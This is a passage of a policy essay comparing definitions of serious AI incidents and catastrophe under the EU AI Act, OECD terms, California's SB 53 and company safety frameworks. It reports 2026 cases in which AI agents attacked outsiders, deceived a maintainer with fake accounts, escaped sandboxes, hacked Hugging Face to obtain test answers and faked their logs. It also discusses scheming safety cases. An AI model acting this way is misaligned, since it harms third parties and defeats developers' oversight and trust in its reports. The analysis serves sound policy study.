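On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The template follows the code of practice. In the initial report, a company gives the incident's dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes its response and recommends actions for the authorities. The full report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns the company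 has noticed, such as data on near misses.

While an incident is unresolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to act legal, the template has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The Commission's separate draft template for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has one.

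### Which rules already apply

The duty for general-purpose models is already in force. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin to enforce them on 2 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

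For high-risk systems, the EU has postponed the main rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, sets two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are part of regulated products, such as lifts

Legislators gave their reasons in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Technical standards and the national bodies that would oversee the rules were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

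The postponement does not mention Article 73, which is in a later chapter of the Act, so the duty to report has formally applied since August 2026. But the postponed rules include the ones that determine which systems are high-risk. Without them, it is unclear who would have to report, and a regulator would struggle to enforce the duty before December 2027. Most systems already on the market by the new dates will come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

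The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on the guidance until 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission's page still presented the text as a draft at the end of May. Anyone relying on the draft's interpretation of "irreversible" or "large scale" should check whether a final version has replaced it.

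The draft is already partly out of date because it treats AI in machinery as subject to Article 73, but the Digital Omnibus moved machinery to the group of products that the Article does not cover. The Omnibus also means that a company making both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it will usually report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

### Systemic risk

The definition of a serious incident covers harm that has happened. For large dangers that have not yet caused harm, the Act has a separate term, "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must meet three conditions:

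- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", for example when thousands of products built on one model all inherit the same flaw.

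This comes much closer to the outcomes that worry people who study existential catastrophe. The code of practice requires companies to consider four systemic risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It also mentions concentration of power and damage to democratic processes as risks to consider. Harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse is, under the code, one sign that a risk is systemic.

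Systemic risk is still not a definition of catastrophe, because it has no threshold for how much people must lose. A "significant impact" on the market could be far smaller than a disaster. For example, a model that made hiring across Europe less fair might qualify. The definition could also miss a slow loss of human influence caused by many ordinary AI systems, because that risk would not be specific to the most advanced models.

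Lawyers can also disagree about what the "systemic risk" label means for a particular model. Read literally, Article 51 applies it to any model with high-impact capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that such capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because a very capable model with nearly perfect safeguards might pose no such risk. The literal reading is easier to apply, since officials need only compare a model with its rivals, but under that reading the label is not a finding that the model could cause a catastrophe.

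Providers of these models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, but they only have to report serious incidents. If a company concludes that its model could help a small group take permanent control of a country, that risk belongs in its risk assessment. The company has no serious incident to report until one of the listed harms or, under the code, a serious security breach occurs.

### The OECD's scale from hazard to disaster

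The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a more graduated set of terms. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) based these terms on a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. They wanted the terms to help countries compare AI failures and learn from them, while leaving each country free to decide which failures to regulate.

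A *hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, including a near miss. An *incident* has caused harm. A *serious incident* has caused a death or another harm on a list much like the EU's. A *disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may "test or exceed its capacity to cope" using its own resources. A *serious hazard* could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

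An imaginary island with a single water treatment plant, where an AI system controls the chlorine, shows how an event moves up the scale:

| What happens | OECD term | Harm in the EU definition? |
|---|---|---|
| The system is about to add a deadly amount of chlorine, but an operator stops it | Serious hazard | No |
| A smaller overdose gives thirty people sore throats for a day | Incident | Probably not |
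| An overdose kills one person | Serious incident | Yes |
| The system wrecks the plant, and the island needs water from abroad for months | Disaster | Yes |

A hazard becomes an incident when harm occurs, and an incident becomes serious when the harm is severe enough. A death always counts as serious, but Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide which other harms do. Several smaller incidents can also count together as a serious one, because the definition includes a "series of events". The thefts from 60 banks could therefore be one serious incident under this definition, though a developer could call them separate incidents under California's law.

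Under the OECD's definitions, a serious incident becomes a disaster when a community can no longer cope easily. This depends on the community's resources as well as the damage, so a death count can't distinguish a disaster from other serious incidents. A large country that lost one water plant could bring in supplies from the next town, so the same failure might not be a disaster there. But a disaster can be local and short, so it may be far less severe than the loss of most of humanity's future. The OECD has no higher category, and "catastrophe" appears in its paper only among examples of severity labels that a classification might use.

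The OECD's terms are broader than the EU's in that they cover the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, so they include harm from deliberate misuse and from systems that work as planned. They also include harm to communities, which in some countries covers damage to democratic processes. A gradual loss of human influence might therefore count as a serious incident. It would be less likely to count as a disaster if the economy and public services kept running smoothly, since nothing would have disrupted the functioning of society.

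*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* uses the OECD's definition to check whether governments require or recommend reports of serious incidents. Of 105 entries on this subject, 27 record such a provision and 78 record that there is none.

### Why a reporting trigger is low

The Commission's draft guidance lists early warning as the first purpose of Article 73. Authorities are supposed to notice dangerous patterns while the harm is still small, which they can do only if companies report small harms.

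Suppose twelve countries use the same AI system to rank emergency calls, and it wrongly treats one kind of stroke as minor. Two people die in each country over a year. The deaths look like bad luck to each ambulance service. Under Article 3(49), each death is a serious incident. National authorities must pass each report to the Commission, where someone could notice the pattern after three or four reports. If the law required reports only of single incidents with more than 50 deaths, nobody would have to report any of these 24 deaths.

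A low threshold for reporting is also reasonable, even if most reports lead to nothing. An unnecessary report takes up some staff time at a company and a regulator, while a missing one may allow a fault to kill more people. But officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one, which is the Commission's argument for reading the clause on fundamental rights narrowly.

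The same features make "serious incident" a poor definition of catastrophe. The term covers both a single hospital admission and the extinction of humanity through an AI malfunction. A year with one serious incident could be far worse than a year with 400, if the one was a plague that killed millions and the 400 were hospital admissions. The number of reports can also change for reasons unrelated to harm, and will probably jump when the rules for high-risk systems start to apply. It will leave out many deaths that companies report under medical device law.

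People could hand over control to AI systems lawfully and gradually without any of the listed harms occurring, so a low number of reports doesn't prove that AI is safe.

Confusing serious incidents with catastrophes could also weaken the warnings that incident reports provide. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's lawyers, but not its investors if newspapers describe every serious incident as a near-catastrophe. The company would then have a reason to argue that borderline cases don't qualify as serious incidents.

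Legislators would create a similar problem if they used this trigger for a drastic measure, such as banning a model. A single hospital admission could then lead to a ban. Courts and regulators would be under pressure to interpret "serious" much more strictly, and authorities would stop receiving the reports of smaller incidents they need to prevent larger harms.

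## Choosing the number of deaths and dollars

A definition of catastrophe needs a higher threshold than one hospital admission, but existing thresholds vary widely. California and New York set theirs at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), set a much higher one. They count harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

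The UK's National Protective Security Authority, which advises on threats such as terrorism, rates harm on a scale with several levels. Harm counts as severe if a single incident causes 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties, or billions of pounds in losses, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

Academic definitions set even higher thresholds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives several million deaths as an example and treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones. In their 2008 edited book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković counted a disaster as a global catastrophe if it caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, but not if it caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They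 left the cases in between vague.

The last column of the table divides the money by the number of people, using the lower end of any range.

| Definition | People | Money | Implied price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | $20 million |
| UK protective security scale, "severe" | 101 to 1,000 dead, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds | About £10 million per death |
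| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 dead | Tens of billions of pounds | About £10 million |
| OpenAI's severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, too small to count | 10,000 dead | $10 billion | $1 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, large enough to count | 10 million dead | $10 trillion | $1 million |
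| *Dimensional Characterization* | Several million dead | No figure | None |

OpenAI also uses a lower threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. It mentions that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. An attack that killed 500 people would be well above the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s threshold but below the *Preparedness Framework*'s.

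OpenAI's higher number may not last. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and none of the rules depends on a number of deaths or dollars.

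Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of a catastrophe, which was almost the same as OpenAI's example. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, issued in April 2026, made two small wording changes, neither of which Anthropic described as a significant change of substance. One clarified when a model counts as greatly speeding up AI research. Google DeepMind has deliberately avoided choosing a number.

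### The implied price of a death

US agencies put a price on preventing deaths when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the "value of a statistical life", the amount a large group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $137 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13.7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That total is not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. The Department of Transportation used $13.7 million in 2024, and the Environmental Protection Agency's standard figure is about $11.5 million in 2024 prices.

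The state laws imply a value of $20 million per death, about one and a half times the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million. At the department's figure, 51 deaths are worth about $700 million, so the laws' $1 billion threshold for property damage is slightly higher than their threshold for deaths. The July 2025 version of SB 53 required more than 100 victims and the same $1 billion, which implied only $10 million per victim. Legislators moved the implied value from below the department's figure to above it, though nobody involved has publicly given that as a reason for the change.

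OpenAI's numbers imply a value of about $100 million per person, about seven times the Department of Transportation's official value. A cyberattack that cost $60 billion and killed nobody would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, although it would be equivalent to about 4,400 deaths at the official value. The $100 million estimate is rough because "thousands" could mean anything from 1,000 to 10,000, and "hundreds of billions" anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the implied value could be as low as $10 million or as high as $1 billion. Forecasters' cut-offs vary even more, from $100,000 per death in the MIT study to $2 billion in one question to the LEAP panel.

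A drafter may have good reasons to depart from the official value. People can rebuild property, and expensive disasters are more common than ones that kill thousands, so a drafter can reasonably require a large sum before calling a purely financial loss a catastrophe. A very low value per death is harder to defend. Bostrom and Ćirković's $1 million would be far too low for a US law, because it equates a $10 trillion loss with 10 million deaths, which US agencies would value at $137 trillion. But they were outlining a vague concept for the whole world, and the US figure reflects American incomes.

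The state laws count a serious injury the same as a death. A gas attack that kills 10 people and seriously injures 60 passes the threshold, but a bombing that kills 50 and injures nobody else does not. The Department of Transportation values avoiding a serious injury about a tenth as much as avoiding a death. By that standard, 51 serious injuries are worth about $73 million, less than a tenth of the property threshold.

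There is still a practical argument for adding deaths and injuries together. Whether a badly injured person survives depends partly on how quickly an ambulance arrives, which has little to do with how dangerous the AI model was. Counting injuries also avoids waiting to see who recovers. The UK scale instead lists deaths and casualties separately, with roughly ten casualties for every death. OpenAI's compliance framework mentions only deaths beside its $1 billion figure, but it also adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes serious injuries.

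Inflation also lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold. At 3% a year, $1 billion will buy in twenty years what about $550 million buys now, so the state laws will apply to smaller and smaller property losses, while the number of deaths they require stays the same. Agencies usually raise the value of a statistical life as prices and incomes rise. If it grows by 4.5% a year, it will exceed the laws' $20 million per death in about nine years.

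Economic growth has a similar effect because the same accident destroys more value in a richer economy. Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion was about a sixth of the world's annual output in 2008, but only about a tenth by 2022. Legislators could avoid this by linking the threshold to a price index, or to national output if they care about a loss's size relative to the economy. This would make the threshold slightly harder to look up, though tax authorities already adjust many thresholds every year.

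### A safety case that did not define severe harm

Google DeepMind's researchers ran into the problem of the missing number in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 they argued that their Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Their argument had two parts:

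- To cause severe harm, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic understanding of its own situation.
- Tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

Barrett and colleagues examined this argument from outside the company. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the argument's clarity and the decision to publish the tests, but found that it lacked a definition of "severe harm".

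In another paper, DeepMind's researchers described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They excluded anything that happens regularly, such as fatal car crashes, and included the permanent destruction of humanity. They left society to decide which harms in between count as severe.

DeepMind has to decide whether to use its models, and it can't show that the danger is small enough without specifying the danger. It is reasonable to doubt that a company should decide for everyone how many deaths are severe, but the reviewers argued that until society agrees on a threshold, DeepMind must at least state the scale of harm that its safety case covers. Excluding regular harms also has the odd result that a new kind of AI disaster could stop counting as severe simply by becoming common.

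The reviewers built their definition from New York's RAISE Act and the UK protective security scale. Both sources supported a threshold of about $1 billion in losses. For deaths, they followed the UK scale and chose 100, about twice New York's number. They also counted thousands of casualties as severe and required the harm to come from a single incident. They give the death toll as 100 to 1,000 in one place and more than 100 in another. The second wording is better because the first, read literally, would exclude an incident that killed 5,000 people.

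With a numerical threshold for severe harm, the reviewers could test one of the safety case's central premises, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm. DeepMind had used this premise to argue that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers gave two counterexamples in which nobody at the company needed to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

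The UK's losses from the CrowdStrike failure refute the premise if severe harm starts at $1 billion, the reviewers' own minimum. Knight Capital's loss does not, because it was less than half that amount. Neither example would refute the premise if severe harm meant hundreds of billions of dollars, and neither would come close if it meant human extinction. The premise can therefore be false under one definition and still plausible under another, so nobody could judge the argument without choosing a definition.

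The amount of harm also determines how much evidence a reviewer should demand. Safety engineers usually consider how bad a failure could be, how often people would be exposed to it, and whether someone could stop it. They require stronger evidence for a system that could kill people than for one that could inconvenience them. Barrett and colleagues concluded that DeepMind's case needed very strong evidence, but that its test results only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked dangerous abilities in real use.

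They could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it mainly as research. An undefined term is less serious in a research paper than in a product decision. The problem will matter more if companies adopt safety cases routinely. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier training run using reinforcement learning continues. These documents would need to specify the harm they rule out.

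### Why companies act on capabilities

A company can't use a death toll as a warning, because the toll is known only after people have died. Companies therefore watch for capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists several features that company policies share, including a commitment to halt development if a model gains dangerous capabilities before the company has suitable safeguards.

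OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm mainly to choose which capabilities to track. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, there must be a plausible way for the capability to lead to severe harm, and the company must be able to measure it. The danger must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company then sets two thresholds for each tracked capability:

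| Area | "High" capability | "Critical" capability |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert make a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help |
| Self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant | Achieves a generation of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

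A model can meet several of these thresholds with either of two abilities, but the table lists only one of the two for cybersecurity and for critical self-improvement. A model at the high level needs safeguards before release, and one at the critical level needs them during development as well.

In August 2026, OpenAI thought its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold in cybersecurity, and Constantin reports that the company paused work on it. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first at the critical level, and called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI could apply the threshold without waiting for Astra to cause $100 billion of damage, or even estimating how likely that was.

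Several steps separate a model's capability from harm. In *Dimensional Characterization*'s terms, a model that can help make a weapon is a hazard, the release of the weapon is an event, and the deaths are the consequence. The same capability might also help someone develop a vaccine, so a hazard does not always lead to harm.

Suppose tests suggest an 80% chance that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If it can, there is a 2% chance each year that somebody tries, and each attempt has a 10% chance of killing more than 50 people. The yearly risk is then 80% of 2% of 10%, or 0.16%. If only 1% of attempts would kill more than 1,000 people, the risk at that higher threshold is 0.016%. These figures are invented, but they show that the death threshold affects only the last step of the calculation and not the estimate of the model's capability.

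The evidence is best for the first step, since a company can test its own model, but the tests only approximate the real task, and a model might perform badly on purpose. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. It has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. The later steps depend on judgements about who might misuse a model and how well they would succeed. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Preparedness Framework* that safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never happened, for which there are no past cases to count.

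The connection is weakest for self-improvement. OpenAI is concerned that faster AI research could create new dangers before people know how to manage them. That may well be right, but nobody can convert a fivefold acceleration in research into an expected number of deaths. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit addresses loss of control directly, without specifying a number of deaths.

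Capability thresholds also make the number of deaths matter less to what a company does. OpenAI's compliance framework covers harms that kill a twentieth as many people as its definition of severe harm, or cost a hundredth as much. Yet its top two tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the high and critical thresholds of the *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word, and its top tier for cyberattacks does the same, so the lower number of deaths did not lower the level of capability in these tiers. One explanation is that a model able to help kill 50 people with a nerve agent could also help kill thousands, so the same threshold suits both definitions. Another is that OpenAI wrote the capability thresholds first and added the legal number later.

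In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) say a company should first state the greatest risk it will accept, in terms of both the severity and the probability of harm. It should then use an explicit model of how the harm might happen to set capability thresholds, and decide in advance which safeguards each threshold requires. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company received less than 25% for defining the risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

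Precise probabilities may often be guesses, as the 2% and 10% in the example above are. But if a company publishes its guesses, outsiders can challenge them and more easily notice if it later accepts more risk. If it publishes only a capability threshold, outsiders can see when it plans to act but not how much danger it is willing to accept.

### Low numbers and high numbers

A low threshold brings more dangers under a legal duty while they are still fairly small, and gives regulators more events to learn from. If disasters become ten times rarer each time the death toll rises tenfold, then for every 20 events that kill more than 50 people, only one will kill more than 1,000. A regulator using the lower threshold would have 20 cases to study instead of one, and could check whether companies' risk assessments had anticipated them.

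Industries such as aviation became safer largely by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for AI, because the first very large accident could be irreversible and capabilities may improve faster than safeguards. Small disasters may also give little warning of large ones. Engineers would learn little from a hundred software failures about an AI system that hides its abilities until nobody can stop it. This weakens the argument for relying on past events, but not the argument for making companies assess smaller risks in advance.

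The main reason for a high number, according to OpenAI, is that the most severe risks should receive attention in proportion to their size. A team that must assess every way a model might contribute to 50 deaths could spend most of its time on fairly ordinary attacks and too little on a pandemic that might kill millions. OpenAI adds that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

False alarms are also expensive when the response is drastic. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of its most capable training runs, and that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. A company might take such steps to prevent hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If it had to take them whenever a model might contribute to a much smaller loss, it would stop training far more often.

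But focusing on large, countable harms can exclude other dangers. OpenAI's first framework had a critical threshold for a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. The company removed persuasion from the 2025 version because the risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unconvincing. He agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

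Lowering the number of deaths would not necessarily bring persuasion back into scope, since a model could swing an election without killing anyone. OpenAI's compliance framework covers harmful manipulation, which the EU's code requires companies to consider. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has set no capability tiers for manipulation, preferring to monitor models after release.

A drafter can also set several thresholds and attach a different duty to each. A company might have to assess any risk of more than 50 deaths, have outsiders review the assessment if the toll could exceed 1,000, and halt development if it could reach a million and no adequate safeguards exist. Each threshold would still be somewhat arbitrary, but a mistake about whether an attack could kill 900 people or 1,100 would change only whether the company needed the outside review.

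## Testing the definitions on events of 2026

This section applies three tests to five cases that people debated in 2026. The tests are SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, the list of harms in Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, and the loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. The verdict often depends on something that an invented case would specify but nobody has established in the real one, such as what an AI model contributed to a death or whether many deaths count as one event.

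### Attacks on outsiders during a British test

In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve cybersecurity challenges. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems and found that some agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The team contained the incident within about an hour. AISI had run the test 122 times across several models and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs.

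In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

On the known facts, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report the incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Because this incident caused no harm, only the fourth kind, deception, could apply. The model did use fake accounts to deceive the project's maintainer, and Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the model's conduct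 "a severe form of dishonesty". But SB 53 counts only deception against the model's own developer.

SB 53 exempts conduct during an evaluation only in its clause on deception, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". If a tester invites a model to deceive its developer to see whether it will, nobody has to report the deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exception as covering a test that OpenAI was running earlier that summer, when its models broke into another company's systems. Arnold and Llerena read the exception as too narrow to cover that test, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill on a set task, not to provoke an attack on an outsider.

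The narrower reading fits the words better and makes more sense, since the people an agent attacks never agreed to take part in a test. The clause on loss of control has no exception for tests, so if the agents in Britain had escaped control and injured somebody, Anthropic would have had to report it. The reporting duty covers any incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, and the law does not limit it to incidents in California or to tests that the developer runs itself.

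If the code had done damage, people would have argued about who was responsible. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI named five features of its own work that may have contributed, including switching off some of the models' safeguards, deliberately giving the agents internet access, and not telling them explicitly what they must not do there. Under SB 53, the model could still have made a material contribution even if careless testers were also to blame. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall, which makes it harder to attribute the behaviour to a misunderstanding.

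A misunderstanding is more plausible in four other incidents that Anthropic found in its own records. An evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. A person who honestly believed they were in a simulation might not be guilty of theft, so the model's beliefs could matter under the part of SB 53 that covers conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. They would matter less for a cyberattack, which the law lists separately and does not require to be a crime.

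These incidents are also hard to count. AISI declared one security incident, although it involved 19 actions in 10 separate runs. Anthropic counted four incidents, all of which came from one partner's evaluations and the same kind of configuration error. As with the imaginary thefts from 60 banks, the counting method could determine whether any damage passed SB 53's threshold. A definition that refers to "a single incident" should specify whether a shared cause, time or victim makes several events count as one.

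The result under the EU definition is only illustrative, because the test took place outside the EU and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* lists unexpected behaviour as an example of an incident, so the agents' actions would probably meet that part of the definition. They would not meet the other part, because they caused none of the listed harms. Measured by lost value, the event is nowhere near a catastrophe.

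### A research model that reached the internet

In September 2026 an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company reports that it now runs frontier training without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

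SB 53 was in force by then and would apply if the model's training had passed the law's computing threshold. The outcome depends on the loss-of-control clause, which requires a death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so this clause would not have required a report even if OpenAI had completely lost control of the model for a week.

The clause on deception might have applied. If the model only used a connection that someone had left open, it deceived no one. If it disguised what it was doing to avoid detection by OpenAI's monitors, OpenAI would also have to decide whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. An outsider would need the model's activity logs to tell these cases apart.

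The event does not meet Article 3(49)'s definition of a serious incident, again because it caused none of the listed harms. The test is illustrative here too, since the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a company puts a model on the market.

The event also does not count as catastrophic under the lost-value definition, because the model's behaviour mostly revealed a danger that already existed. Somebody who learns that a powerful model got past its restrictions may reasonably conclude that the future is in more danger than they had thought, and lower their estimate of its expected value. But imaging does not count such a discovery as a loss, as in Greaves's case of the secret dictatorship. If the scare led OpenAI to contain its later models better, the event may even have raised the expected value of the future.

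All three definitions therefore exclude an event that stopped work at one of the world's leading AI companies for eleven days. That is reasonable for a definition of catastrophe but much less so for a reporting rule, because near misses show how a disaster might happen while doing little harm. Fortune (2026) reports that some security experts had expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths and is remembered mainly because it changed how people ran and regulated reactors.

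### Experience under SB 53

The most direct test of SB 53 so far came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in a closed environment when agents built on them escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board agents were using to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack.

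At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had been killed or injured, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena had been less certain in July. They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, but no public information at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide. Arnold and Llerena considered the requirement of a "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest to meet, because the attack had caused limited financial harm and was far from causing mass injury.

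The evidence of deception became stronger after Snow spoke at the hearing, which made the case at least closer than it had looked then. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which is close to what the clause describes. It is still arguable whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An unsupervised cyberattack is on SB 53's list of conduct, and hundreds of agents had carried one out while concealing some of what they did. But stealing test answers from one company is very far from $1 billion in property damage.

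Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes a company resolve such questions before it has to report anything, although reports are meant to help people resolve them. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on what OpenAI allowed. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had detected irregularities in May, but the outside researchers could study only 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. An official trying to learn what caused the attack would therefore still lack part of the answer.

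Nobody outside the state government can check how many incidents companies have reported. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is due from January 2027. Even legislators don't seem to know. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A summary with no incidents could mean that none met the definition, or that companies failed to report some that did.

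Enforcement has been just as hard to see. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. The allegation concerned a broken promise, so it did not depend on anybody being hurt. California's attorney general brings civil actions under SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, but as far as the public record shows, California had announced no penalty under the law by early December.

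This is an awkward result for a law meant mainly to produce evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way for governments to learn about AI risks before committing to stricter rules, and it concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In 2026 the most important information came from companies that chose to publish it, from Hugging Face as the victim, and from researchers to whom OpenAI had given access.

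Several of those involved now want to change the law. OpenAI has asked for a tougher version, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, after dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which, according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026), would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require companies to disclose incidents in which they lose control of a model.

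Requiring disclosure would do more than lowering the threshold to cover events like those of 2026. The British test, the September incident and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so they would fall below a threshold of one as well as a threshold of 50.

### The strike on a school in Minab

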